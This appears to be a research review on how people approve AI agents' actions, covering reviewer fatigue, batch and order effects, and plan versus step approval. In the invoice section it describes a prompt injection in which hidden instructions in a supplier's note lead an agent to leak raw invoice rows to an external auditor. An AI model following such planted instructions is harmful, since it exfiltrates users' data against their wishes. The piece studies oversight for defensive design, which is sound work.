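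The Norwegian study, which followed 148 radiologists who read the mammograms of 610,104 women, did find a drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases after a break, the radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers per thousand women, a fall of 5%, and made 10 fewer unnecessary recalls per thousand, a fall of 19%. The researchers had no data on missed cancers. Radiologists may also have saved difficult cases for later or received the higher-risk women first.

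Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat the two countries' results as partly different. One reason they give is that English readers spend longer on each case, so they lose less by speeding up. But the English estimate works out to a fall of about 4% over 100 cases, close to Norway's 5%. The main difference may be that only one result was statistically significant.

### When to stop looking and when to raise the alarm

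Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain these patterns with the multiple-decision model, which other researchers developed to account for why people miss rare targets. In this model, a reader examining an image makes a series of small decisions. The reader looks at one spot and judges whether it is suspicious enough to call a target. If it isn't, the reader decides whether to look at another spot or stop and declare the image clear.

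The outcome depends on a decision threshold, as in the signal detection model, and a quitting threshold, which is how much the reader searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people search for less time and demand stronger evidence, but their ability to tell targets from harmless spots (d′) stays the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that the same happens over a long session. Their data fit this proposal, since reading time fell, the decision threshold rose and d′ showed no clear change.

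A higher threshold can remove many false alarms and few detections, as a rough calculation shows. In the first 30 cases of a working day, readers recalled 4.7% of women without cancer, and by cases 91 to 200 they recalled 3.5%. Their threshold therefore rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. If a reader catches 80% of cancers at the start and d′ is constant, the same rise lowers detection to 76%. Among 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, the reader makes 12 fewer false alarms and misses 0.4 more cancers. The reanalysis could easily have failed to detect such a small loss.

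This does little harm in screening because screeners start with a low threshold and recall women on slight signs of cancer. Anthropic's testers did not start with a low threshold. They refused a dangerous command 17% of the time early in a session and 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The screeners' rise of 0.14 in the threshold would lower 17% only to about 14%. Reaching 5% takes a rise of about 0.69, which is five times as large, and the testers got there in fewer decisions. Either the testers' thresholds rose much more than the screeners' did, or something else changed as well, such as how much of each command they read or which testers were still there.

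The two thresholds call for different changes to an approval prompt. A reviewer who stops reading halfway through a long command will miss a deletion at the end, however cautious they are, so putting the risky part first would help. A reviewer who reads the whole command but isn't concerned by the deletion needs a clearer account of what it would destroy.

### Why did screeners hold up better than testers?

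Nobody has run an experiment that would answer this, and the two groups differ in nearly every way. Even so, some possible explanations are more convincing than others.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues emphasise self-pacing as one difference. Mackworth's observers had only a moment to catch each signal, while a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. In one study of 22 airport screeners, performance declined over time only when bags arrived quickly. But an approval prompt also waits for an answer, so self-pacing can't be the main difference unless the testers felt rushed for another reason, such as wanting to finish the coding task.

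Training and feedback are more plausible explanations. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. They audit their results against their colleagues', take a yearly test and have regular reviews of cancers found between screenings, so a reader who grows careless is likely to find out eventually. But a tester who approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's study saw nothing go wrong. Ordinary users of agents are often in a similar position, because the damage from a bad approval may appear much later or never be traced back to it.

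The stakes also differed, since a woman may die if a screener misses her cancer, while the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. The usual complaint about laboratory studies of vigilance is that little is at stake, and some psychologists think the conditions of those studies create the decline they measure. If they are right, people might sustain their performance better on their own projects than the testers did. But a developer who refuses an action unnecessarily delays their own work, whereas the burden of an unnecessary recall falls mostly on the woman and the clinic.

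Expectations may matter too. Screeners know that about one woman in a hundred has cancer and that their job includes finding those cases. A tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts could reasonably have concluded there was nothing to find. The multiple-decision model predicts that someone who expects to find nothing will search less and demand more evidence.

A mammogram screener spends the whole session reading cases, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the reviewer's other work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row with as few interruptions as possible, although they didn't compare interrupted sessions with uninterrupted ones.

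Taking more breaks may not improve tired reviewers' decisions. After a break, Israeli judges granted more requests, while English screeners recalled more healthy women without a measurable increase in cancers found. Both groups moved away from their default, but only the judges' change looks like an improvement. A developer may likewise refuse more proposed actions after lunch, which helps only if some of the additional actions refused are dangerous.

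## How do the other items in a batch change the judgment of one item?

A reviewer may judge the same command differently among file reads than among deletions. A break changes how long the reviewer has been working, but not what else is in the batch. The interview studies showed that neighboring candidates affect how a candidate is judged, and other research suggests that the whole batch matters too. Much of that research studied people who rate search results or review code.

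### The first items set the scale

*Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) describes a classic demonstration of anchoring by Tversky and Kahneman. People had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 had a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in reverse had a median estimate of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups anchored their estimates on the first few numbers they saw.

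Early items in a batch can instead push later judgments in the opposite direction, because the reviewer judges later items by comparison with them. In a 2013 experiment by Scholer and colleagues, 82 people rated how relevant documents were to three search topics, one document at a time. The first 20 documents, about 40% of the total, were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group. As Shokouhi and colleagues summarise the result, people who started with many highly relevant documents gave lower ratings later on, and people who started with poor ones gave higher ratings. Scholer and colleagues called this effect threshold priming.

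A newcomer to a topic doesn't know how good the documents get, so a middling one looks valuable after 20 useless ones. The participants came from one university and knew little about the topics, which probably left them more open to influence than experts would be. Relevance also has no fixed unit, so it is reasonable to judge documents partly against each other. A command's danger is less relative, because whether it destroys data doesn't depend on the commands before it. But a reviewer with no written standard for "too risky" may still base a standard on the first few prompts.

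Scholer and colleagues recommended showing assessors documents of several relevance levels early. The equivalent for approvals would be to show a new reviewer one harmless, one borderline and one dangerous example request before the first real one.

The closest thing to a later replication with human raters varied the whole surrounding set, not just its opening. In a laboratory study, Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, placed the same documents in different sets. Some sets contained documents drawn at random, or ones that a classifier was unsure about. Others contained documents chosen because they were likely to be relevant. Assessors judged the shared documents relevant 54% of the time in the first kind of set and 42% in the sets rich in relevant material. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and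 it has the direction that threshold priming predicts. (*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) applies the priming design to language models, with middling documents placed after either useless or excellent ones.)

In the signal detection model, a drop from 54% to 42% corresponds to a rise in the threshold of about 0.3 standard deviations, about twice the rise among mammogram readers over a long session. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.3 and a threshold of 2.05, refuses 60% of harmful prompts. If a batch full of alarming requests raised that threshold by 0.3, the reviewer would refuse only 48%. This assumes that the other items in a batch affect judgments of danger as they affect judgments of relevance, which nobody has tested.

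### A different pull from the last item

Shokouhi and colleagues ran an experiment to test how a single preceding document affects the rating of the next one. They took 400 Bing queries and chose three documents for each, two as anchors and one as the target. One group of professional assessors rated the target without an anchor, and two other groups rated it right after one of the anchors. The 220 assessors rated documents Bad, Good or Perfect, and each label was the majority rating of three assessors.

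After a relevant anchor, the assessors tended to repeat their rating. If they had rated the anchor Good, they were most likely to rate a relevant target Good too, and the same held for Perfect. After a Bad anchor, however, they were less likely to choose Bad than assessors who saw no anchor.

The repetition and threshold priming could both happen in the same batch, although they seem to contradict each other. Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that one document may lead an assessor to expect something similar next but hardly changes the assessor's idea of how good documents can be. After 20 excellent documents, comparison with the whole run might lower a middling document's rating, while the excellent document just before it might raise the rating a little.

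The evidence that the previous item pulls the next rating toward its own is weaker. Shokouhi and colleagues grouped the targets by the rating that assessors had given the anchor. An assessor who favors the label "Good" will give it to both documents even if neither influences the other, and a majority vote among three people only partly removes this problem. The result is also statistically strong only for Good anchors. The published p-values for Bad and Perfect anchors, 0.003 and 0.009, match a test with one degree of freedom, but a test with three labels has two degrees of freedom, which would raise the p-values to about 0.01 and 0.03.

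### Files further down the list

When a tool shows several items together, their order also affects how much attention each one gets. Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, 26,685 of which had comments from people. Files shown earlier received more comments, with a correlation of −0.20 between position and number of comments.

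The correlation between position and comments remained when Fregnan and colleagues controlled for test files, the number of changed lines and the number of commenters. Without such controls, alphabetical order could produce this pattern even if reviewers' attention did not lapse. Test files, for example, tend to come last and attract fewer comments wherever they appear.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change to five short files. They put one defect in the first file and another in the last, and randomly assigned which came first. In the "corner case" defect, the code denied customers at membership level 2 their 10% discount. In the "missing break" defect, a missing line doubled the shipping cost for British addresses.

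| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

When the corner case's file came last, 18 of 50 reviewers found the corner case, compared with 34 of 56 otherwise. The detection rate was 25 percentage points lower, a drop of about two-fifths. The paper's headline figure of 64% is larger because it measures the drop in odds, the ratio of reviewers who found the corner case to those who missed it.

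Fregnan and colleagues report no significant effect of position for the missing break, but this doesn't show that position made no difference. The detection rate was nine points lower in the last file, and with so few people, the data are compatible with anything from a modest effect in the opposite direction to one as large as the corner case's. The difference between the position effects for the two defects could easily be due to chance.

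Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last. Of the fifty participants who found exactly one of the two, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so a defect's position probably affected whether participants found it, even in a review of only five files.

Participants also had the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Yet when asked, about three-quarters said that position had not affected their results. People may therefore be unreliable at reporting whether order affects their own judgments.

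In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) examined whether a different order would help, using reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial product. They filtered 51,566 reviews down to 9,475 in which several files had changed and some of those files had comments. They again found a link between position and comments, but it was weaker (−0.12). They then calculated where the commented files would have appeared if the tool had listed the files with the most changed lines first. Their main score is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first commented file, so a perfect score is 1.

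| Order | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 |
| Alphabetical | 0.54 |
| Most changed lines first | 0.56 |

The comments came from people who had reviewed the files in alphabetical order, and nobody reviewed them sorted by size. This favors alphabetical order, so the small gain from sorting by size may be an underestimate. Sorting by size made no significant difference for files that reviewers had overlooked in the first round and commented on only later, which are the files it is most important to show earlier.

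*Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test in which reordering files led 29 expert reviewers to leave 23% more comments and made them somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention. But a sorted list might also bias reviewers if they treat an item's position as a judgment of it. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) describe shuffling search results before assessment to keep assessors from overrating the highly ranked ones.

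Fewer comments matter only if more defects get through. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, followed 756,814 files from multi-file pull requests to see whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the test for a bug fix was loose. It counted any commit whose message contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail". Also, only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison partly reflects their size.

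The same study found that each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds roughly halve between a two-file and a ten-file pull request. Reviewers could spread their attention just as thinly across an approval screen that lists ten actions, even if each action has its own button, because having to click every button doesn't ensure that they read the tenth action as carefully as the first.

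### When harm is rare

Two lines of research lead to opposite predictions about how people judge an item when its batch has a low base rate of harmful items.

Psychologists such as Jeremy Wolfe ask people to search cluttered images for a target and vary how many of the images contain one. When few do, people miss a larger proportion of the targets. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to classify items one at a time, such as dots ranging from blue to purple. They report that when blue dots became rare, people began calling purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it.

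Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe the contradiction in terms of the decision threshold. When targets are rare, people become less likely to call an ambiguous item a target in visual search, but more likely to do so in the dot task.

The higher threshold in visual search is at least partly sensible. Let p be the base rate and R the cost of a missed harmful item divided by the cost of a false alarm. In the signal detection model, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

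k = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[(1 − p)/(pR)].

With d′ = 2.3 and R = 50, the best threshold is about −0.55 if half of the items are harmful. The reviewer then catches 99.8% of the harmful items and refuses 71% of the harmless ones. If 1% are harmful, the best threshold is about 1.45, which catches 80% and refuses 7%. So even an ideal reviewer misses a larger share of harmful items when they are rare, because catching the rest would mean refusing too many harmless ones. The reviewer with a threshold of 2.05 has set it higher than R = 50 justifies.

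By this formula, concept change moves the threshold in the wrong direction. But if a reviewer is already too lenient, a push toward strictness would happen to help.

Which of the two effects occurs at an approval prompt probably depends on what makes the request hard to judge. If the danger is obvious once seen but easy to overlook in a long command, the task resembles visual search, and missed targets are the more likely problem. If the whole action is in plain view and the reviewer must decide whether it is too risky, the task resembles judging the dots. After weeks without a real threat, the reviewer may start to see installing an unfamiliar package as a threat. Feedback may also matter, because a reviewer who learns after each decision whether it was right doesn't have to rely only on recent items to decide what counts as too risky.

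Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the clearly dangerous command less often late in the session. That result fits missed targets better than a widening idea of harm. A reviewer could still show both effects in one afternoon by approving a hidden deletion and refusing a harmless package.

The results of studies of search assessors mostly agree with those of Levari and colleagues. Assessors judged documents to be more relevant when relevant ones were scarce, both in Roegiest and Cormack's study and in an earlier one by Smucker and Jethani (2010). Concept change should appear in this task because assessors see each document in full and must decide where a vague category ends.

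A low base rate doesn't always mean more mistakes. In *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, people judged sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. They made the most mistakes at 90% and the fewest at 50%, though the difference between 10% and 50% was not significant. But even 10% is ten times the base rate assumed here for approval prompts.

### Keeping each day in balance

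Reviewers can also judge an item differently because they want the batch to look normal. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, call this narrow bracketing. An interviewer who expects to recommend half of all applicants may try to recommend about half of each day's applicants, even though a day is an arbitrary grouping and some days bring better applicants than others.

Other papers by Gino have faced allegations of data tampering, so the source of this paper's data matters. Gino obtained the interview records from a university's admissions office and passed them to Simonsohn. In a statement on Many Co-Authors (2023), a site where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, Simonsohn wrote that he believed nobody had tampered with these records and that he was not planning a retraction. All but one of the files showed no gap between their creation and their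 last edit, and many of the applicants were traceable as students of that university. The admissions office no longer had the original records, so he could not compare the files with them, and the result stands without outside confirmation of the data.

Simonsohn and Gino studied 9,323 interviews of business school applicants by 31 interviewers, who saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored them from 1 to 5. They compared each score with the average that the same interviewer had given earlier that day. When that average was 0.75 points higher (one standard deviation), the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admissions test, to make up the loss.

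Test scores and work experience showed no sign that weaker applicants tended to follow stronger ones, so that doesn't explain the decline. Simonsohn and Gino also argue against a contrast effect, because interviewers rated five specific qualities, such as communication skills, and those ratings did not clearly depend on the earlier ones. But the estimate for the average of the five ratings was more than half as large as the main estimate, so contrast could still account for part of the result.

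The timing better supports bracketing. For each extra point in the day's average score so far, the next score fell by an estimated 0.03 in the second interview of the day and about 0.10 in the fourth. The drop was also largest in the last interview of the day, after which no chance remained to restore the balance. In the German interviews that Radbruch and Schiprowski studied, the previous candidate's influence shrank over the sequence. The two studies may therefore have found different effects, one tied to the previous candidate and the other to the day's scores so far.

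Simonsohn and Gino propose three possible causes. Interviewers may be making an error close to the gambler's fallacy, they may find it simpler to apply a long-term target to each day, or they may fear that someone checking their work will find a lopsided day suspicious.

Approval batches could create the same pressure. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests and handles them in batches of 20 would refuse an average of 0.6 per batch, so a third refusal in one batch might feel like overreacting. Yet even if requests are independent, about one batch in 50 should contain three or more refusals. Such batches will be more common if one bad instruction leads an agent to propose several harmful actions, and a private quota on refusals would do the most harm in those batches.

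### One database command in two batches

Suppose an agent asks to mark every order more than a year old as archived in a company's live database. The command would change thousands of rows, and the team could undo it from a backup in an afternoon. The reviewer rates requests on a danger scale from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 5.5. This request would get a 5 if it came alone.

In one batch, the command follows ten trivial reads, each rated 1. In the other, it follows three attempts to delete whole tables, each rated 9. The comparison formula from the interview study, V = q + σ(q − n), gives a rough idea of the effect. With σ at 0.25, the command's rating rises from 5 to 5 + 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 6 after the reads, so the reviewer refuses it. After the deletions, it falls to 5 + 0.25 × (5 − 9) = 4, so the reviewer approves it.

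Other influences complicate this prediction.

| Influence | After ten trivial reads | After refusing three deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Scale set by earlier items | Refuse | Approve |
| Expectation of harm | Approve, if the reviewer skims | Refuse, if closer reading reveals the risk |
| Pull of the last answer | Approve | Refuse |
| Private quota | Little effect | Approve |
| Evidence about the agent | Slight reassurance | Refuse, if the same agent proposed the deletions |

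The other items in a batch can change how severe a command seems only if the reviewer reads it. After ten read-only queries, the more likely failure is that the reviewer takes the command for another routine query and approves it without reading it. A reviewer who does read it will probably be stricter than usual. After three deletions, the reviewer is more likely to read the whole command, and the danger is that it will seem mild by comparison.

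The reviewer should give the same answer in both batches unless the same agent proposed the deletions. Stating the number of rows and the age of the last backup in the prompt might help, because the reviewer could then judge the danger without relying on the neighboring requests.

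## Should people approve actions one by one, in bundles or as a plan?

The request to archive old orders got its own yes or no, whichever requests appeared around it. An agent could instead ask for a single approval of a group of actions or a whole plan. The reviewer would make fewer decisions, but each would cover more and rest on different information.

### One task, three ways to ask

Consider a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send an external auditor the summary totals only. This task is the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. It could take twelve steps:

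- Steps 1–4: list the invoice folder, then read the invoices, the payment records and the suppliers' notes
- Steps 5–9: match invoices to payments, mark mismatches, calculate totals, create `report.csv` and fill it in
- Steps 10–12: look up the auditor's address, draft an email and send it with `report.csv` attached

| | Twelve prompts | Three bundles | One plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the reviewer decides | Before each step | Before each stage | Before any work starts |
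| What the reviewer can see | The exact step, but little of what led to it | The steps in one stage, as far as the agent can predict them | The purpose and order of the task, but few details |
| What the reviewer can refuse | Any single step | A whole stage | The whole approach |
| What a refusal holds up | One step | Three to five steps | The whole task, but no finished work is lost |

In the paper's example, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The plan can't show this, because the user approved it before the agent read the note. The prompt for step 9 might show it, but writing invoice rows to a local file looks harmless. At step 12, the recipient is approved, the email tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file still breaks the user's instruction, but the reviewer can only tell by connecting the attachment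 to step 9. Asking about steps 10–12 together doesn't help, because the agent copied the rows into the file in the previous stage.

Bundles also make it harder to act on a doubt about one step, because refusing that step means refusing the others too. Suppose, as before, that allowing a harmful action is fifty times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and that a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that one step is harmful. If the step comes alone, approving it has an expected loss of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.95, so the reviewer should refuse. If the step comes in a bundle with three steps that are certainly harmless, refusing has an expected loss of 3 + 0.95 = 3.95, so the reviewer should approve despite having the same doubt. Letting the reviewer strike out a single step would solve this problem.

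When an agent asks for approval, some users want to suggest an alternative instead of only answering yes or no. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Four of them wanted to do this.

### Why a rejected plan isn't proof of careful review

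Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, and Anthropic suggests that they scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but the two rates can't establish it, because a plan contains many actions. If a reviewer objects to 3% of actions, independently of each other, and rejects any plan that contains one of those actions, the reviewer will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of plans with 16 actions. The gap could therefore arise without any extra care. (Real objections cluster, and few people would reject a plan over every small fault, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

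People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. The agent may have misunderstood the request, chosen a library the team doesn't use or proposed more work than the user wanted. Seven of the 12 Magentic-UI users added personal preferences at the planning stage. Sending a plan back also wastes little work, because nothing has run yet. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans, and its experiment with a planted dangerous command tested only single prompts.

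*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a better test of plan review. In the study, 248 people used an agent in a simulated environment for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could intervene as it carried out the steps, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

Participants were willing to change plans, but their changes often made good plans worse and did little for the worst one. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. In the three tasks where the agent's plan scored 5, editing lowered the average to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the task with the worst plan, editing raised the score from 2.0 to about 2.3.

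They were also poor at recognising flawed plans. He and colleagues scored whether each participant's trust in a plan was warranted, from 0 to 1. Every group averaged at least 0.75 for the three good plans. No group averaged more than 0.27 for the three flawed ones, and being able to edit the plan made no significant difference. Most people seem to have trusted the plan whether or not it was flawed.

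Of 717 tasks with a perfect plan (rated 5), 235 still ended with the wrong result. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In one travel task, the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could intervene during the steps got the right result 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who couldn't. Agents have improved a great deal since this study, so failures should now be rarer, but a plan still can't show details that the agent settles later.

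A sensible outline can make errors harder to notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran a second study with 12 people, eight of them from the first, who judged finished tasks using different summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable.

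In one task from their first study, for example, participants asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. A plan to look up the prices, multiply by the number of visits and compare the totals would have been sound, so reviewing it would not have revealed the estimate.

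### Showing the reviewer what came before

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether people catch more bad requests when they can see the earlier steps. Its 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
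- The detailed prompt added exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log added the user's original instructions and a full record of events in order of time.
- The summary screen contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

In the invoice example, the reviewer learned from the summary that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this was a violation.

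| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, participants with the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each screen, and the paper doesn't report random assignment.

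People also approved harmless requests less often, so part of the improvement came from being stricter overall. In the signal detection model, d′ (discrimination) rises from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the summary, and the threshold for refusing falls from about 1.4 to 1.1. If only the threshold had changed, unsafe approvals would have fallen from 55% to about 43%. Strictness accounts for roughly two-fifths of the drop in unsafe approvals, and better discrimination for the rest.

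Real queues contain far fewer unsafe requests than the study, where half were unsafe. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, the summary would stop about three more harmful actions than the conventional prompt. It would also lead to 58 more refusals of harmless ones and add almost five hours of reading. If allowing a harmful action is fifty times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the extra refusals would be worth it, before counting the reading time. But people probably wouldn't behave the same way, because those who rarely see a harmful request tend to become more lenient and read less.

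The summary did not help with the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

A summary's accuracy also depends on the software that writes it. In a separate test on 120 violations, the paper's monitoring program detected 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. Participants in the study saw only correct summaries, so the study doesn't show what they would do with a wrong one.

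In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people either the ordinary record of an agent's work or a new screen that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked them to the evidence. People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% and 73%), but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. These differences are rough because there were so few participants, though confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Looks Fine to Me*.

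However, one clear advantage of the summary screen over a bundle is that the reviewer sees several steps but decides on only one, so refusing the email doesn't undo the reconciliation.

### Splitting a change and comparing its parts

If designers group actions, they have to choose which ones belong together. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed two unrelated changes to a small computer game: a new behavior for an enemy character and a reorganization of existing code. Half received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The code contained three planted defects.

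| | One combined request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it could also be due to chance, since the researchers ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The experiment gives little evidence that splitting helps people find defects, but it is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Splitting may mainly help reviewers understand which parts of the code belong together. For example, one reviewer of the combined request raised a false alarm because they thought only one class used a certain method, when others used it too.

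Seeing several items together can also change how people weigh their features. Christopher Hsee showed this in the 1990s with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Researchers call these two situations separate and joint evaluation. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they can compare it with another dictionary.

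Approval prompts contain numbers like that. A reviewer may not know whether to worry about a command that will change 4,000 records, and seeing a second command that changes 12 helps them judge the number. But the reviewer doesn't have to choose between the two commands and may need to refuse both, and changing 4,000 records can look acceptable next to a command that deletes a whole table. Showing the usual size of such a change would provide the scale without that side effect. Hsee's participants were setting prices rather than judging risks, so this is only a suggestion for designers to test.

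### When should the agent stop and ask?

People approve a plan before the agent starts work, whereas approving actions one by one spreads their decisions throughout the task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies another option, in which the agent carries out several steps and then asks whether the result so far is right.

An initial study of eight people supervising agents found a common routine. The user checks the latest result and, if it looks wrong, goes back through the steps to find the first error. The user then explains the correction, and the agent redoes everything from that point. If step 3 is wrong, the agent has to redo two steps if it asks for a check after step 4, but ten if it waits until after step 12.

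Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right, and let c, d and r be the seconds needed to check a result, inspect one step and redo one step. If all steps are alike, a check after n steps has an expected cost of

c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)[md + (n − m + 1)r], summed over m from 1 to n,

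where m is the position of the first error. (This leaves out the time to explain the correction, which is the same under any schedule, and any new errors after it. The full model includes those new errors.)

With the values they used for image editing (c = 10, d = 3, r = 10 and p = 0.91), checking a 12-step task every four steps takes about 61 seconds, compared with about 72 for checking only at the end. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, checking only at the end is faster, taking about 20 seconds compared with about 34.

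Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a difference of 13.5%. Intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

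These results concern time, not safety. In the model, a wrong item in a shopping cart and a deleted database are both simply steps to redo. The model also assumes that users find the error once they look, but participants in the first study failed to do so in 5 of 40 trials. Most importantly, each check comes after the steps have run, which is too late to stop a payment, an email or a permanent deletion. Under the model, a more reliable agent also gets fewer checks, even if its rare remaining errors are disastrous. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that future versions require a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

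### How many requests can one person review?

The usual argument for bundles and plans is that people can't give dozens of prompts their full attention. Turan built a simulation to explore the consequences. Software called a guard scores the risk of each proposed action, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the others to a person. The person's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far:

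r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

ℓ is the number of reviews and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to C, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability at the 45th review is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%.

Dangerous actions run without review if the guard sends too few actions to the reviewer, but the reviewer misses more dangerous actions if the guard sends too many. Turan looked for the share of actions to send that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

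| Capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, more review makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. But Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and a curve that falls this steeply almost guarantees that reviewing everything won't be best. The curve also doesn't match evidence from real reviewers well. English mammogram readers kept finding cancers at nearly the same rate over 200 cases, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

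The 64% and 72% are also not suitable targets for a real queue, because Turan chose the 125 test actions to be difficult and labeled 83 of them dangerous. A guard that sent 64% of ordinary actions to a person would mostly be sending harmless ones.

The formula also implies that order matters. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 examines all 125 actions. Of the 83 dangerous ones, 37% get through if they come first and 74% if they come last. Reviewing the riskiest requests first would therefore help a reviewer who tires in this way, at least where the requests come from separate tasks and can wait.

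The simulation seems to favor larger units of approval because its formula counts every review equally, however much there is to read. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 could handle only two invoice tasks with twelve prompts each, but eight tasks with three bundles each. If a bundle of four steps takes as much attention as four prompts, however, bundling saves only clicks. Removing requests that need no decision, such as listing the invoice folder, is a more certain saving.

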